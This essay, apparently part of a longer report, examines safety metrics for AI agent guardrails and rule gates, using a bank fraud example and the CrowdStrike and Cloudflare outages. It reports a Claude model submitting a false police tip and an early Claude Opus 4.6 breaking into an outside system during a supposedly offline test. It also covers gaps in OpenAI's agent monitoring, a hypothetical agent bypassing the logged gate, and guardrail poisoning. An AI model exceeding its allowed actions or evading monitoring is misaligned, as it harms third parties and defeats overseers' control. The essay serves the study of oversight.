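AdaptiveGuard can look even faster. In their own tests, Yang and colleagues found that it needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence against a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used filter. But every update depends on a trigger. When a prompt x arrives, the filter turns it into a vector f(x) and calculates how far it lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

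d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here μ is the average vector of the safe or the unsafe prompts, and Σ describes how widely the training prompts spread in each direction, so a given gap counts for more in a direction where prompts vary little. The filter treats a prompt as new and starts an update only if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold.

This suits disguised attacks, which tend to look strange. Yang and colleagues report that the detector caught 95.5% of the unfamiliar attacks in their tests. But misinformation about territory or physical dangers is written in ordinary sentences. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on those two subjects, the trigger never fired, so the filter never adapted and its scores in the table are low for both.

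The comparison comes from the makers of a competing product, and Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard to catch disguised attacks, not new subjects. But Ming and colleagues were fairly generous to AdaptiveGuard, letting it train on the full set of examples for the other four threats even though its detector had flagged only 20% to 60% of them. Some of its updates were then faster than Sangfor's, though its final scores were lower on all six threats.

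AdaptiveGuard's average update time would make the system look quick, but it would include only four updates. It would leave out the two threats the system missed, because they produced no update to time. Medical statisticians deal with a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They record those patients as having survived *at least* a certain number of months, because leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. A record of exposure windows could treat open ones the same way ("at least 60 days so far"), but only if somebody outside the system knows the threat exists.

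A fixed gate has the same weakness, except that people trigger its updates. If the bank's staff write new rules mainly in response to complaints, a fraud that customers do not notice will not lead to a rule, however fast the release system is.

### A false police tip

In the summer of 2026, a mistake by one of Anthropic's models went unnoticed for more than two months. The company was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders and submitted a form claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description.

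Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is Claude submitting sensitive forms that it should not have. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the report's explanation that Claude's instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive.

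A rule was missing, and it would have been easy to add. According to the police account in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and then stopped the automated test. Anthropic told the police on October 7. The exposure window was at least 72 days, and for nearly all of that time nobody knew anything was wrong, so even releasing a new rule instantly would have made almost no difference.

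The incident caused almost no harm. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and it had never reached the detectives. Officials did not explain why it was marked that way, so it is hard to say whether a good filter or luck kept the detectives from wasting time on it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". That seems fair, since the test could have sent a more believable tip at any point in those 72 days.

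The instructions to Claude relied on the model to follow them, so they were not a fixed gate. A gate that blocked every form submission would have stopped the tip. But someone would have had to think of that rule in advance, and the people who wrote the instructions evidently did not.

Anthropic took even longer to discover another incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet access, and the company didn't find out until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier search had covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three similar incidents. The company had relied on an AI agent for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. This allowed it to disclose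 the three incidents by July 30, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Software patches

The best evidence that speed prevents harm comes from software security. When a company publishes a patch, it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new. Every user learns of the danger on the same day, and the company has already written the fix. This removes the long first stage of the bank's window, leaving mostly a race to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

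Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, studied 138 flaws that attackers exploited in 2023. For 41 of them, the first known attack came after a patch was available. Attackers struck within a day of the patch in 5 of those cases, within a week in 12, and within a month in 23. An organisation that installed every patch within a week would have fixed 29 of the 41 flaws (71%) before the first known attack. One that took a month would have fixed only 18 (44%) in time.

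Many organisations take about a month to fix a flaw. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in devices at the edge of a company's network, such as firewalls, which attackers can reach from the internet. Organisations fully fixed only 54% of these flaws over the year, taking a median of 32 days. An organisation that is late won't necessarily be attacked, since the first known attack may hit someone else. But taking a month instead of a week leaves it exposed for much longer, and in this case it can avoid the extra exposure by working faster.

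Even in this case, a fast user can shorten but not avoid exposure to flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, as they did with the other 97 flaws in Mandiant's study. VulnCheck, a company that tracks such attacks, found that about 32% of the flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day of their public listing.

Time to patch is also a broader measure than lead time. It starts when the patch becomes available, so it includes the time a company spends deciding whether to install it. A company could leave a patch in a queue for 30 days, commit the change on the 31st and release it an hour later. Its lead time would be one hour, but its customers would have been at risk for a month. The evidence from patching therefore supports a fast response overall, but it supports a short lead time only where the release itself delays the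 response, for example if attackers strike within a day and every release takes two days.

The bank would be in a similar position if another bank sent it a list of account numbers that thieves were using. It would have nothing left to discover and little to decide, and customers could lose money until the gate blocked those accounts.

### When to hurry

A shorter lead time reduces harm when the danger is active, people already know about it, and the waiting rule will stop it. The share of total harm it prevents depends on the length of the rest of the window. If the bank's monitoring had caught the fake invoices within an hour and staff had written a rule in another hour, the window would have been 50 hours, with about 10 harmful transfers. Halving the lead time would still prevent 5 transfers, but that would be almost half of the total instead of 2%. Lead time therefore becomes worth measuring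 closely once an organisation is good at noticing dangers.

Haste adds risk when the time comes out of the work that makes a rule correct. Say the bank can release a day earlier by skipping the final test. This is worth doing only if:

harmful events per day × average severity × days saved > chance that the test would catch a serious mistake × cost of that mistake

For the fake invoices, the left side is 5 × $2,000 × 1 = $10,000. If one rule in 20 has a serious mistake that the test would catch, such as blocking thousands of honest payments, and the mistake would cost $300,000, the right side is $15,000, and the bank should run the test. If the thieves were making 50 transfers a day, the left side would be $100,000, and the bank should skip it. This comparison is hard to make during an attack because staff have to guess most of the numbers.

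Harvey would call this a false choice, because DORA's research has repeatedly found that speed and stability go together for most teams, and that the best teams do well on both. Harvey recommends making each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to understand and reverse. That is good advice, and a bank that automates its tests may become both faster and safer. But the fast teams in the research may be fast because their tests are good, so a bank cannot count on the same result if it gets faster by dropping a reviewer.

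Ming and colleagues chose to have a person confirm each threat before the system retrains. This step, together with preparing the evidence, takes 2 of the 16 hours. They accept the delay because the check keeps the evidence clean and makes the system hard to poison. Without it, an attacker might influence what the next version learns by sending the guardrail carefully chosen conversations.

The safest way to act fast is often to use a crude measure first and a careful one later. When Anthropic found the false tip, it could stop the whole test with little disruption, so it did not need a well-designed rule about web forms. A bank cannot stop all payments, but it can set the gate to hold every payment to a changed account number until staff have phoned the supplier. Some honest payments will be late, but the thefts will stop within hours, and the engineers will have time to test a narrower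 rule properly.

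## Change failure rate and the failures it counts

A rule that the bank rushes out can itself do harm by blocking honest payments, approving fraudulent ones or making the gate crash. Change failure rate is meant to measure how often updates go wrong. The bank had to reverse one of the 40 updates it made in a year, so its rate is 2.5%.

The change failure rate counts an update as a failure only if staff have to repair or reverse it immediately. Anyone who uses the rate to measure safety assumes that the bank makes enough updates to estimate it, that the failures are about equally bad, that somebody notices them, and that the number of updates reflects something real.

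### Splitting the updates

The bank could halve its rate to 1.25% by splitting every update in two, without preventing any harm. Adding trivial updates would also lower the rate. If staff made 60 corrections to the wording of the gate's error messages, the number of updates would rise from 40 to 100 and the rate would fall to 1%.

A bank that splits its updates, following Harvey's advice to keep changes small, may really have fewer or milder failures. But the change failure rate also falls when a bank splits updates only to look better, so an outsider cannot tell from the rate whether anything has improved. The number of failures per million payments is a better guide here, because a bank cannot lower it just by splitting its updates.

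When a team ships more updates, its failures can also grow much faster than its change failure rate. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI more than doubled the changes Spotify's engineers merge each month, and that the company reviewed its quality controls as a result. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that in a 2026 DORA model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. At those rates, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would go from 5 failures a month to 12.

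### What 40 updates can show

Now suppose the bank has a year with no failures at all. Its reported rate is 0%, but it may have been lucky. If each update has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, then the chance that n updates in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is usually taken to be the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

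(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 40 updates it gives 7.5%, and solving the equation exactly gives 7.2%. The bank could therefore have a year with no failed updates even if its process breaks about one update in 14 in the long run.

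| Updates | Failures | Reported rate | Highest plausible true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 53% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

To show that fewer than 1% of its updates fail, the bank would need about 300 updates in a row without a failure. At its present pace that would take seven and a half years, and its staff, software and the frauds it faces would all have changed by then.

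With so few updates, the reported rate also varies widely by chance. If the true rate stays at 2.5%, the bank has a 36% chance of a year with no failures and a 26% chance of a year with two or more, a reported rate of at least 5%. A manager could praise the staff one year and reprimand them the next even though their work hadn't changed.

A bad record is more informative than a good one. If 12 of the 40 updates had failed, the true rate would almost certainly be above 15%, and the bank would know it had a problem.

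The rule of three also assumes that the next update will be like the earlier ones. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that differed from its earlier ones.

### Rule updates that caused outages

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on their computers to detect signs of an attack. The company often changes what the sensor looks for by sending it a small file of matching rules. These files contain data and no code, so the sensor resembles a gate whose engine stays the same while people change its rules.

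On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules for detecting attacks that abuse the channels between programs on a Windows computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the format for these rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor had never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules had no wildcard there, so the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

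The checks missed the problem because the program that validates new rules also mistakenly expected 21 values, and every automated test used a wildcard in the last field. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes how the company released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff. It did not release rule files in stages, so any online Windows computer with a recent sensor could receive the faulty one immediately.

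CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, the file had made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A dashboard that measured recovery time only up to the withdrawal would show a respectable figure, but some customers waited more than five days to get their computers back.

A July 2019 failure at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, is even closer to the bank's situation because it began with a firewall rule. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a minor change to a rule against attackers who insert their own code into web pages. The new rule contained a badly written search pattern that made the software try a huge number of ways to match a text. A simplified version of the pattern needs 23 steps to match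 "x=x" and 555 steps when 20 letters follow the equals sign. On real traffic, the full pattern used up all the available computing power.

The process behind the update was exemplary. A colleague approved it, it passed the tests, and it went live 11 minutes after the engineer merged it, reaching Cloudflare's machines worldwide within seconds. The tests checked that the firewall blocked attacks and let ordinary requests through, but not how much computing power it used. The rule was meant to run in a mode that blocks nothing, like the flag-only trial that Kaptein and colleagues recommend, but the software still has to evaluate a rule in that mode. Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic in an outage that lasted 27 minutes. Engineers ended it by switching off the entire set of firewall rules, and left the rules off for another 45 minutes while they confirmed the cause and prepared a fix.

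The next outage on that scale came on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a data file that its software uses to recognise bots. A program rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network. When engineers changed the permissions on a database, the program began to collect duplicate entries, the file exceeded a size limit, and the software that read it crashed. Cloudflare's timeline shows about three hours of serious disruption, although the company later put the failure at two hours and ten minutes. Because the file was updated automatically, this system was not a fixed gate. No person had reviewed the new version, and nothing checked its size before it went out.

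Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare engineers were rushing to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the main change gradually but found that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They switched off the tool's test rules through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used this off switch on a rule of that type, and using it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

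On the day before each outage, the failure rate would have looked fine:

- CrowdStrike had released four rules in the new format, and all of them had worked. That is a failure rate of 0%, but four successes are compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. CrowdStrike nevertheless lists these successes among its reasons for releasing the next rules.
- Cloudflare's firewall team handled 476 rule changes in 60 days. If only the July update needed an urgent repair, the rate was 0% before the outage and 0.2% after it.
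- The bot file went through 288 rebuilds a day, so a single good day would have added 288 successes. The change that broke it was made to a database, and a count of updates to the bot file would not include it.
- The off switch had worked on several earlier occasions, but none of them tested the kind of rule that failed.

A change failure rate of 0.2% is the same whether the failed update delayed a few web pages or took down most of a global network. This is a more serious problem than being unable to predict a particular accident, which no failure rate can do. The four cases here show that one failure can do more harm than hundreds of ordinary ones. They cannot show how common such disasters are, because companies publish long reports mainly about their worst failures.

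### Failures that nobody reports

All four outages were impossible to miss. A mistake in a rule often isn't.

Suppose the bank wants to hold every payment above $1,000 to an unfamiliar account. The engineer thinks the gate's limit is in cents and enters 100,000, but the limit is in dollars. The rule now holds only payments above $100,000, so payments on fake $2,000 invoices go through. No honest customer is inconvenienced, so nobody complains, and the bank records the update as successful.

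If the engineer makes the opposite mistake, the rule holds every payment above $10. Suppliers phone within the hour, staff reverse the update, and the bank records a failure. The change failure rate therefore mostly reflects rules that are too strict. Pressure to keep the rate low gives staff a reason to write rules that are too lenient.

The reported rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of failures that staff notice and repair immediately. If four of the bank's 40 updates were bad and staff caught only one, the true rate is 10% and the reported rate is 2.5%. If the bank then improves its monitoring and catches all four, its reported rate will quadruple.

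During Cloudflare's November outage, some customers were still on an older version of the software, which gave every visitor a bot score of zero instead of crashing. Those customers saw no error pages, but any who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people.

Late discovery can also cause a failure to be counted against the wrong change. CrowdStrike released the sensor with the missing value in February 2024, and that release would have counted as a success for almost five months. The failure would then have counted against the July rule file, although that file only exposed an existing mistake.

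DORA's fifth metric, the deployment rework rate, fills part of this gap, but only for mistakes that somebody finds. It is the share of deployments that are unplanned and happen because of an incident. If the bank finds the $100,000 mistake after three months and corrects it, the correction counts as rework, even though the original update never counted as a failure.

### DORA's evidence on speed, approval and AI

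DORA's case for its metrics rests on much more evidence than a few accidents. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and sorted them into seven groups. The two best groups, which together made up 40% of respondents, combined fast delivery with low instability.

Teams with a low failure rate do not usually achieve it by hardly ever changing anything. But 15% of the survey's respondents belonged to a group that is stable and slow, and a cautious bank could easily be in it. The survey also relies on people's reports about their own work at one moment, so it cannot show that a particular team would become more stable by speeding up.

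In *Accelerate* (2018), DORA's founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered more slowly and had no lower change failure rates. The argument for the gate starts from the fact that people approve every update, but approval by outsiders is weak evidence of safety if it does not reduce failures.

However, that finding is based on change failure rate. An outside reviewer who spots the $100,000 mistake prevents a failure that the rate would never have counted. The research gives the bank good reason to doubt that a committee will prevent crashes, but it does not show whether a fraud expert should read each new rule.

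In DORA's 2025 survey, 95% of respondents used AI in their work. Greater AI use was associated with faster delivery, which reversed the previous year's result, but it was still associated with more instability. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that if two people have the same traits, processes and environment, the one who uses more AI will report being more effective and having less stable releases.

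Google Cloud (2025) argues that AI increases the volume of changes, which causes instability unless a team has strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback. This explanation is plausible and suggests that a bank should improve its tests before it lets AI draft most of its rules. AI tools have improved a great deal since DORA ran the survey in mid-2025, but the rise from 5% to 6% in its 2026 model is consistent with the survey's findings.

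LeadDev's *DORA metrics are lying to you and AI is making it worse* (2026) argues that the metrics can improve while engineers understand their systems less and less, because AI writes code that nobody fully grasps. A team can score well on recovery by reversing a bad change within minutes, without ever learning why it was bad. The article describes an outage in which a rollback quickly restored service, but nobody on the call could explain the cause.

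It also warns about changes that never pass through the pipeline a team measures, such as a supplier altering its login rules. The article offers anecdotes and no data, but Cloudflare's November outage is a good example of this second warning. The bot system failed because of a database change that its own update process did not cover. LeadDev recommends keeping the metrics and attaching a note that lists the system's dependencies, the known limits of the figures and the risk of outside changes. The bank's note might state that the failure rate excludes changes to the supplier database, which the gate uses to decide whether an account is familiar.

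### Counting harm and limiting it

A low failure rate is still worth having. If the bank kept an honest count over several hundred updates and almost none needed an urgent repair, that would be good evidence that its updates rarely crash the gate or block large numbers of customers. The bank could then update its rules often without much fear of breaking something, which helps when a new kind of fraud appears.

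The simplest improvement is to weight each failure by the harm it did. Suppose two banks each make 40 updates. Four of the first bank's updates fail, and each failure costs customers $500. One of the second bank's updates fails and costs customers $3 million. The first bank's failure rate is four times as high (10% against 2.5%), but its average harm per update is $50, compared with $75,000 at the second.

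However, weighting failures by past harm misses the harm an update could still cause. On July 18, 2024, CrowdStrike's new rules had done no harm, so a weighted figure would also have been zero. Before each release, the bank should therefore estimate how many payments a faulty update could affect before anyone stopped it. A correction to an error message would score close to zero, while a rule that applies to every payment and goes live everywhere at once would get the highest score, even after a thousand successful updates.

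Staged release reduces that number. The bank's agent makes 12 million payments a year, or about 1,370 an hour. If a faulty rule blocks every payment it is applied to and staff take half an hour to notice, releasing it everywhere stops about 685 payments, while trying it on 1% of payments stops about 7. The bank has to withdraw the rule in both cases, so its change failure rate may be the same.

A small trial catches only common faults. In one hour, 1% of the bank's payments is about 14. If the rule wrongly blocks one payment in 100, the trial has an 87% chance of missing the fault. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 300 payments with no wrongful blocks to rule out a fault that common. That would take 22 hours at 1% of payments, or a little over 2 hours at 10%. No trial of any size will show that a rule is allowing thieves' payments unless someone examines the payments it allowed.

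The delay is harmful when thieves are already at work, so the bank needs a faster route for emergencies. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare decided to release firewall rules in stages but keep instant release for active attacks. The 2025 outages came from other kinds of configuration change, which Cloudflare still released everywhere at once. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan after those outages, says near-instant release is useful but "rarely necessary".

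By spring 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release, with automatic reversal if something goes wrong, to most of its internal configuration changes. Its *Code Orange* (2026) predicts that a repeat of the November mistake would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. Because this forecast concerns one known fault, it is not yet evidence that the effects of a new fault would stay small.

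One change made under this safety programme itself caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task that was supposed to delete only the blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove. Because of a bug, it began to delete all the blocks. It worked through them gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306. Full repair took until late that evening. A change failure rate counts this as one failed change, and the count would be the same if the task had withdrawn all 4,306 blocks.

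## Audit completeness and what a full record proves

The bank logs all 12 million of its agent's actions in full, so its audit completeness is 100%. Suppose an auditor picks a log entry at random and finds a payment of $2,000 to an account the supplier had never used. The entry shows that the gate allowed the payment under version 31 of its rules, and it lists the two people who approved that version.

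The auditor might hope to learn four things from the entry:

1. The gate made a decision about this payment.
2. The decision followed the rule.
3. The right people approved the rule.
4. The rule was right.

The entry is good evidence that the gate made a decision, followed its rule and used an approved version, but not that the rule was right. The rule in version 31 was wrong. An engineer had confused dollars with cents, so the gate held only payments above $100,000. The invoice was fake, and the money went to a thief.

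### What the auditor can check

To prove that a decision happened, the bank needs a log that nobody can alter without detection. Engineers can store with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code, and an outsider who holds a copy of the latest code will notice the change. But the entry proves only what the gate decided, and the payment may still have failed at the next step.

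The auditor can rerun the stored rules on the stored inputs to confirm that the gate followed its rule, but this doesn't check whether the inputs were correct. The gate checks a supplier database to see whether an account is familiar. If a thief first persuades a clerk to add a new account number to that database, the gate will allow the payment, and every rerun will give the same result.

Approval is easy to document, but a signature does not show that the reviewer read the rule. Kaptein and colleagues describe this problem among people who approve an agent's individual actions. A large group of agents produces more requests than people can properly review, and a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time may approve everything.

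More approvals do not always make a safety analysis more reliable, as Boeing found with the batteries of its 787. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) recounts how the battery's maker drove a nail through one cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. The supplier Thales used this conclusion in its risk analysis. Boeing reviewed the work of both companies, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The analysis put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in the first 52,000 flight hours was about 1 in 200,000, but there were two. Every approval was genuine, but each reviewer had relied on the earlier ones, and they all depended on a single documented test.

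Even a complete log cannot show whether a rule is right, because it doesn't record which allowed payments were thefts and which stopped payments were honest. Staff can find out by phoning suppliers, using the log as a full list of payments to choose from. If one allowed payment in 10,000 is a theft, customers are robbed about 1,200 times a year, yet someone who checks 1,000 allowed payments at random has a 90% chance of finding no theft. They would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Staff can do better by checking the riskiest payments, such as the first payment to any new account, but they will then find mainly the kinds of theft they already suspect.

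### Complete out of what?

The bank measures audit completeness as the percentage of actions reaching the gate that have a record in the log. If the agent writes a small program that sends 50,000 orders straight to the payment system, the log still holds a record of all 12 million gate decisions, so completeness stays at 100%. Counting the 50,000 orders would lower it only to 99.6%, even though no rule checked any of them.

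The bank can discover these payments only if it also records them outside the log. Its ledger records all the money that leaves, whether or not the gate checked the payment, so staff can investigate any payment that appears in the ledger but not in the log. Some actions leave no such record. In October 2026, the research group METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

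A log can cover every action and still have no entry that describes the violation. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial firm that must keep its advisers' secrets from its traders. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. The reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent broke a rule by itself, so an auditor can see the breach only by reading the two logs together, even though each log is complete.

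When no rule describes a danger, the gate lets it through and the log still has no gaps. The bank's gate allowed all 210 fake-invoice thefts and logged each one in full.

AI developers also encounter dangers they have not yet described. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of steps before restoring limited access. A perfect record of the earlier tests would have contained none of these failures, because nobody had written a test for them.

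### Confidence without knowledge

Rae and Alexander call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. People expect to learn something about safety from the activity, but decision-makers believe the same things afterwards as before. A genuine test that correctly finds no danger may also leave everyone's beliefs unchanged, so it helps to ask whether the activity would have revealed a danger if there had been one. Rae and Alexander say regulators typically assume that it would.

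Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, turns this question into a calculation:

new odds that the rules are good = old odds × P(result if the rules are good) / P(result if the rules are bad)

Suppose the bank's directors are 90% sure that the gate's rules are good, which is odds of 9 to 1. The log would be equally complete with bad rules, so the 100% figure should leave them 90% sure. Careful record-keepers may also tend to write better rules, though, which would make a complete log some evidence of good ones. If 90% of banks with good rules have complete logs, compared with 60% of banks with bad rules, a complete log multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 13.5 to 1, and the directors should be 93% sure. If the audit report leaves them 99% sure, most of that increase is unjustified.

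Australia's Home Insulation Program is one of Rae and Alexander's cases. In February 2009 the government announced that it would subsidise insulation in private homes, and many new firms and workers entered the trade. Later that month, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand linked to reflective foil insulation, but the officials did not ask for more information. Risk workshops in the following weeks produced a risk register that left out training and workplace safety.

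The program did have audits. Officials initially defined fraud broadly enough to include incompetent installers and poor work, but later focused on financial fraud. Auditors therefore prioritized paperwork, and until October 2009 they inspected fewer than 1% of the installations. Between October 2009 and February 2010, four young and poorly trained installers died, two of them electrocuted because of metal staples in the foil. Auditors could have had complete paperwork for every house and still not known about this hazard.

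Rae and Alexander suggest that safety activities often stop revealing safety problems because their purpose shifts from safety to compliance. Showing that staff carried out an activity is much easier than showing that it made anyone safer. They offer this as a hypothesis. The four well-documented accidents they studied cannot show how often the same activities work well elsewhere.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, draw a related distinction between safety work, which an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as holding risk meetings, and the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. They argue that evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence about the safety of work, which is extremely difficult to measure. At the bank, writing, approving and logging rules is safety work. The equivalent of the safety of work is that thieves do not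 take customers' money and honest payments arrive. The bank has 12 million records of its safety work and only scattered complaints about these outcomes, so its annual report will mostly describe safety work.

### What safety audits correct

In *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power gave an influential explanation of why auditors end up looking at paperwork. He described how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of British public life. Auditors could not easily judge surgery or teaching, so they began to check the organisation's own system for controlling its work. Organisations responded by building systems that were easy to check. Power calls such auditing a ritual because it reassures people whether or not it detects anything, and because a scandal that the auditors missed usually leads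 to demands for more audits.

A fixed gate is very easy to audit. An auditor can verify millions of its decisions by computer in an afternoon, but finding out whether a few hundred invoices were fake takes weeks of phone calls. Power's argument implies that auditors will mostly verify the gate's decisions, but it does not show how often that happens or how much harm results.

In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) read 44 reports on major accidents and collected passages where investigators wrote that an audit could have made a difference but did not. They found nine types of failure. Some auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, some let known problems get worse, and some concentrated on paperwork instead of operations. Audits could also "fail silently", meaning the auditors missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

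Each of these audits came before an accident, so the study cannot show how many other accidents auditors prevented. Investigators also know that an accident followed, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were.

*Audit masquerade*, another study by the same three researchers, avoided part of this problem by examining 327 corrective actions that audits told organisations to take. The episode notes of The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, describe a weak connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked on the podcast whether audits make work safer.

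At the bank, an auditor might find 300 log entries without an approver's name. Engineers would add the names, and the auditor would close the finding. Audit completeness would return to 100%, but adding the names would not stop a theft.

In *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021), MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, recommends combining audits with evaluations. MITRE considers audits necessary for checking whether an organisation meets minimum criteria. An evaluation checks whether the safety programme finds risks and reduces them to an acceptable level. The bank's auditor could confirm that two people approved each rule, while an evaluator could send the agent 200 fake invoices and count how many the gate stops. The gate can fail the evaluator's test even if every record is in order, so a good result is evidence that the gate works.

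### The Nimrod safety case

A written argument for safety can also become a formality. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, concluded that leaking fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

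Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, like those that UL 4600 requires for autonomous vehicles. But those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and Haddon-Cave's review found that the work became a box-ticking exercise. BAE left many hazards unresolved, and the ministry still accepted the task as complete. According to the review, a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

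Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind their authors to look for danger. Rae and Alexander think the new name would cause confusion, but they agree that people's purpose affects what they find. If the bank asks its engineers to demonstrate that the gate is safe, they will collect approvals and logs, but if it asks them to find a way to steal $10,000, they may notice that the limit is in dollars.

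### What records are good for

The log is still useful. Suppose version 32 of the rules wrongly blocks a customer's rent payment. The log records which rule was responsible, so the customer can appeal against that rule. The bank can also find and compensate everyone else whose payment the rule blocked, including those who never complained, and ask the two approvers what they checked. Without the log, the bank might apologise to this customer but leave the rule in place.

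The memory agent may offer no equivalent. It might refuse the same rent payment because of something in its several thousand notes. If its builders saved the notes and the model version, an investigator could establish what the agent had read, then rerun the case many times without certain notes to see which ones affected the decision. The results would be useful, but they would be probabilities, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The agent's own explanation might not be the real reason. No one approved the notes, so the customer would have no reviewer to hold responsible. If the builders saved nothing, the bank could tell the customer only that the agent had refused.

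Records can also reduce harm if somebody searches them. Anthropic was able to discover the January 2026 break-in seven months later because it had kept its test transcripts.

Accountability is valuable even where it prevents no harm. If two banks lose the same number of payments to thieves, a customer has good reason to prefer the one that can explain what went wrong and put it right. Rae and Provan add the practical point that without safety work, an organisation could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and would have to stop its main business. Similarly, a bank that could not account for its agent's payments might reasonably expect its regulator to switch the agent off.

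These are strong arguments for a fixed gate, and the log could provide most of the evidence that gates make it easier to hold a bank to account. But an accountable bank can still lose more of its customers' money than an unaccountable one.

If the bank punishes the person whose name is on a faulty rule, an engineer who notices the mistake with dollars and cents may correct it without telling anyone, and nobody will look for the customers who lost money. MITRE describes a healthy safety culture as one where people can report their errors without fear of reprisal but remain accountable for what they do.

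### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess whether a person should get credit, so the category would cover an agent that scored loan applicants but probably not the bank's payment agent. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, must build them to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which a system may present a risk. Providers and organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would no longer have had its records of a January break-in by August.

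The Act also requires post-market monitoring, which comes closer to testing whether the rules are right. A provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases.

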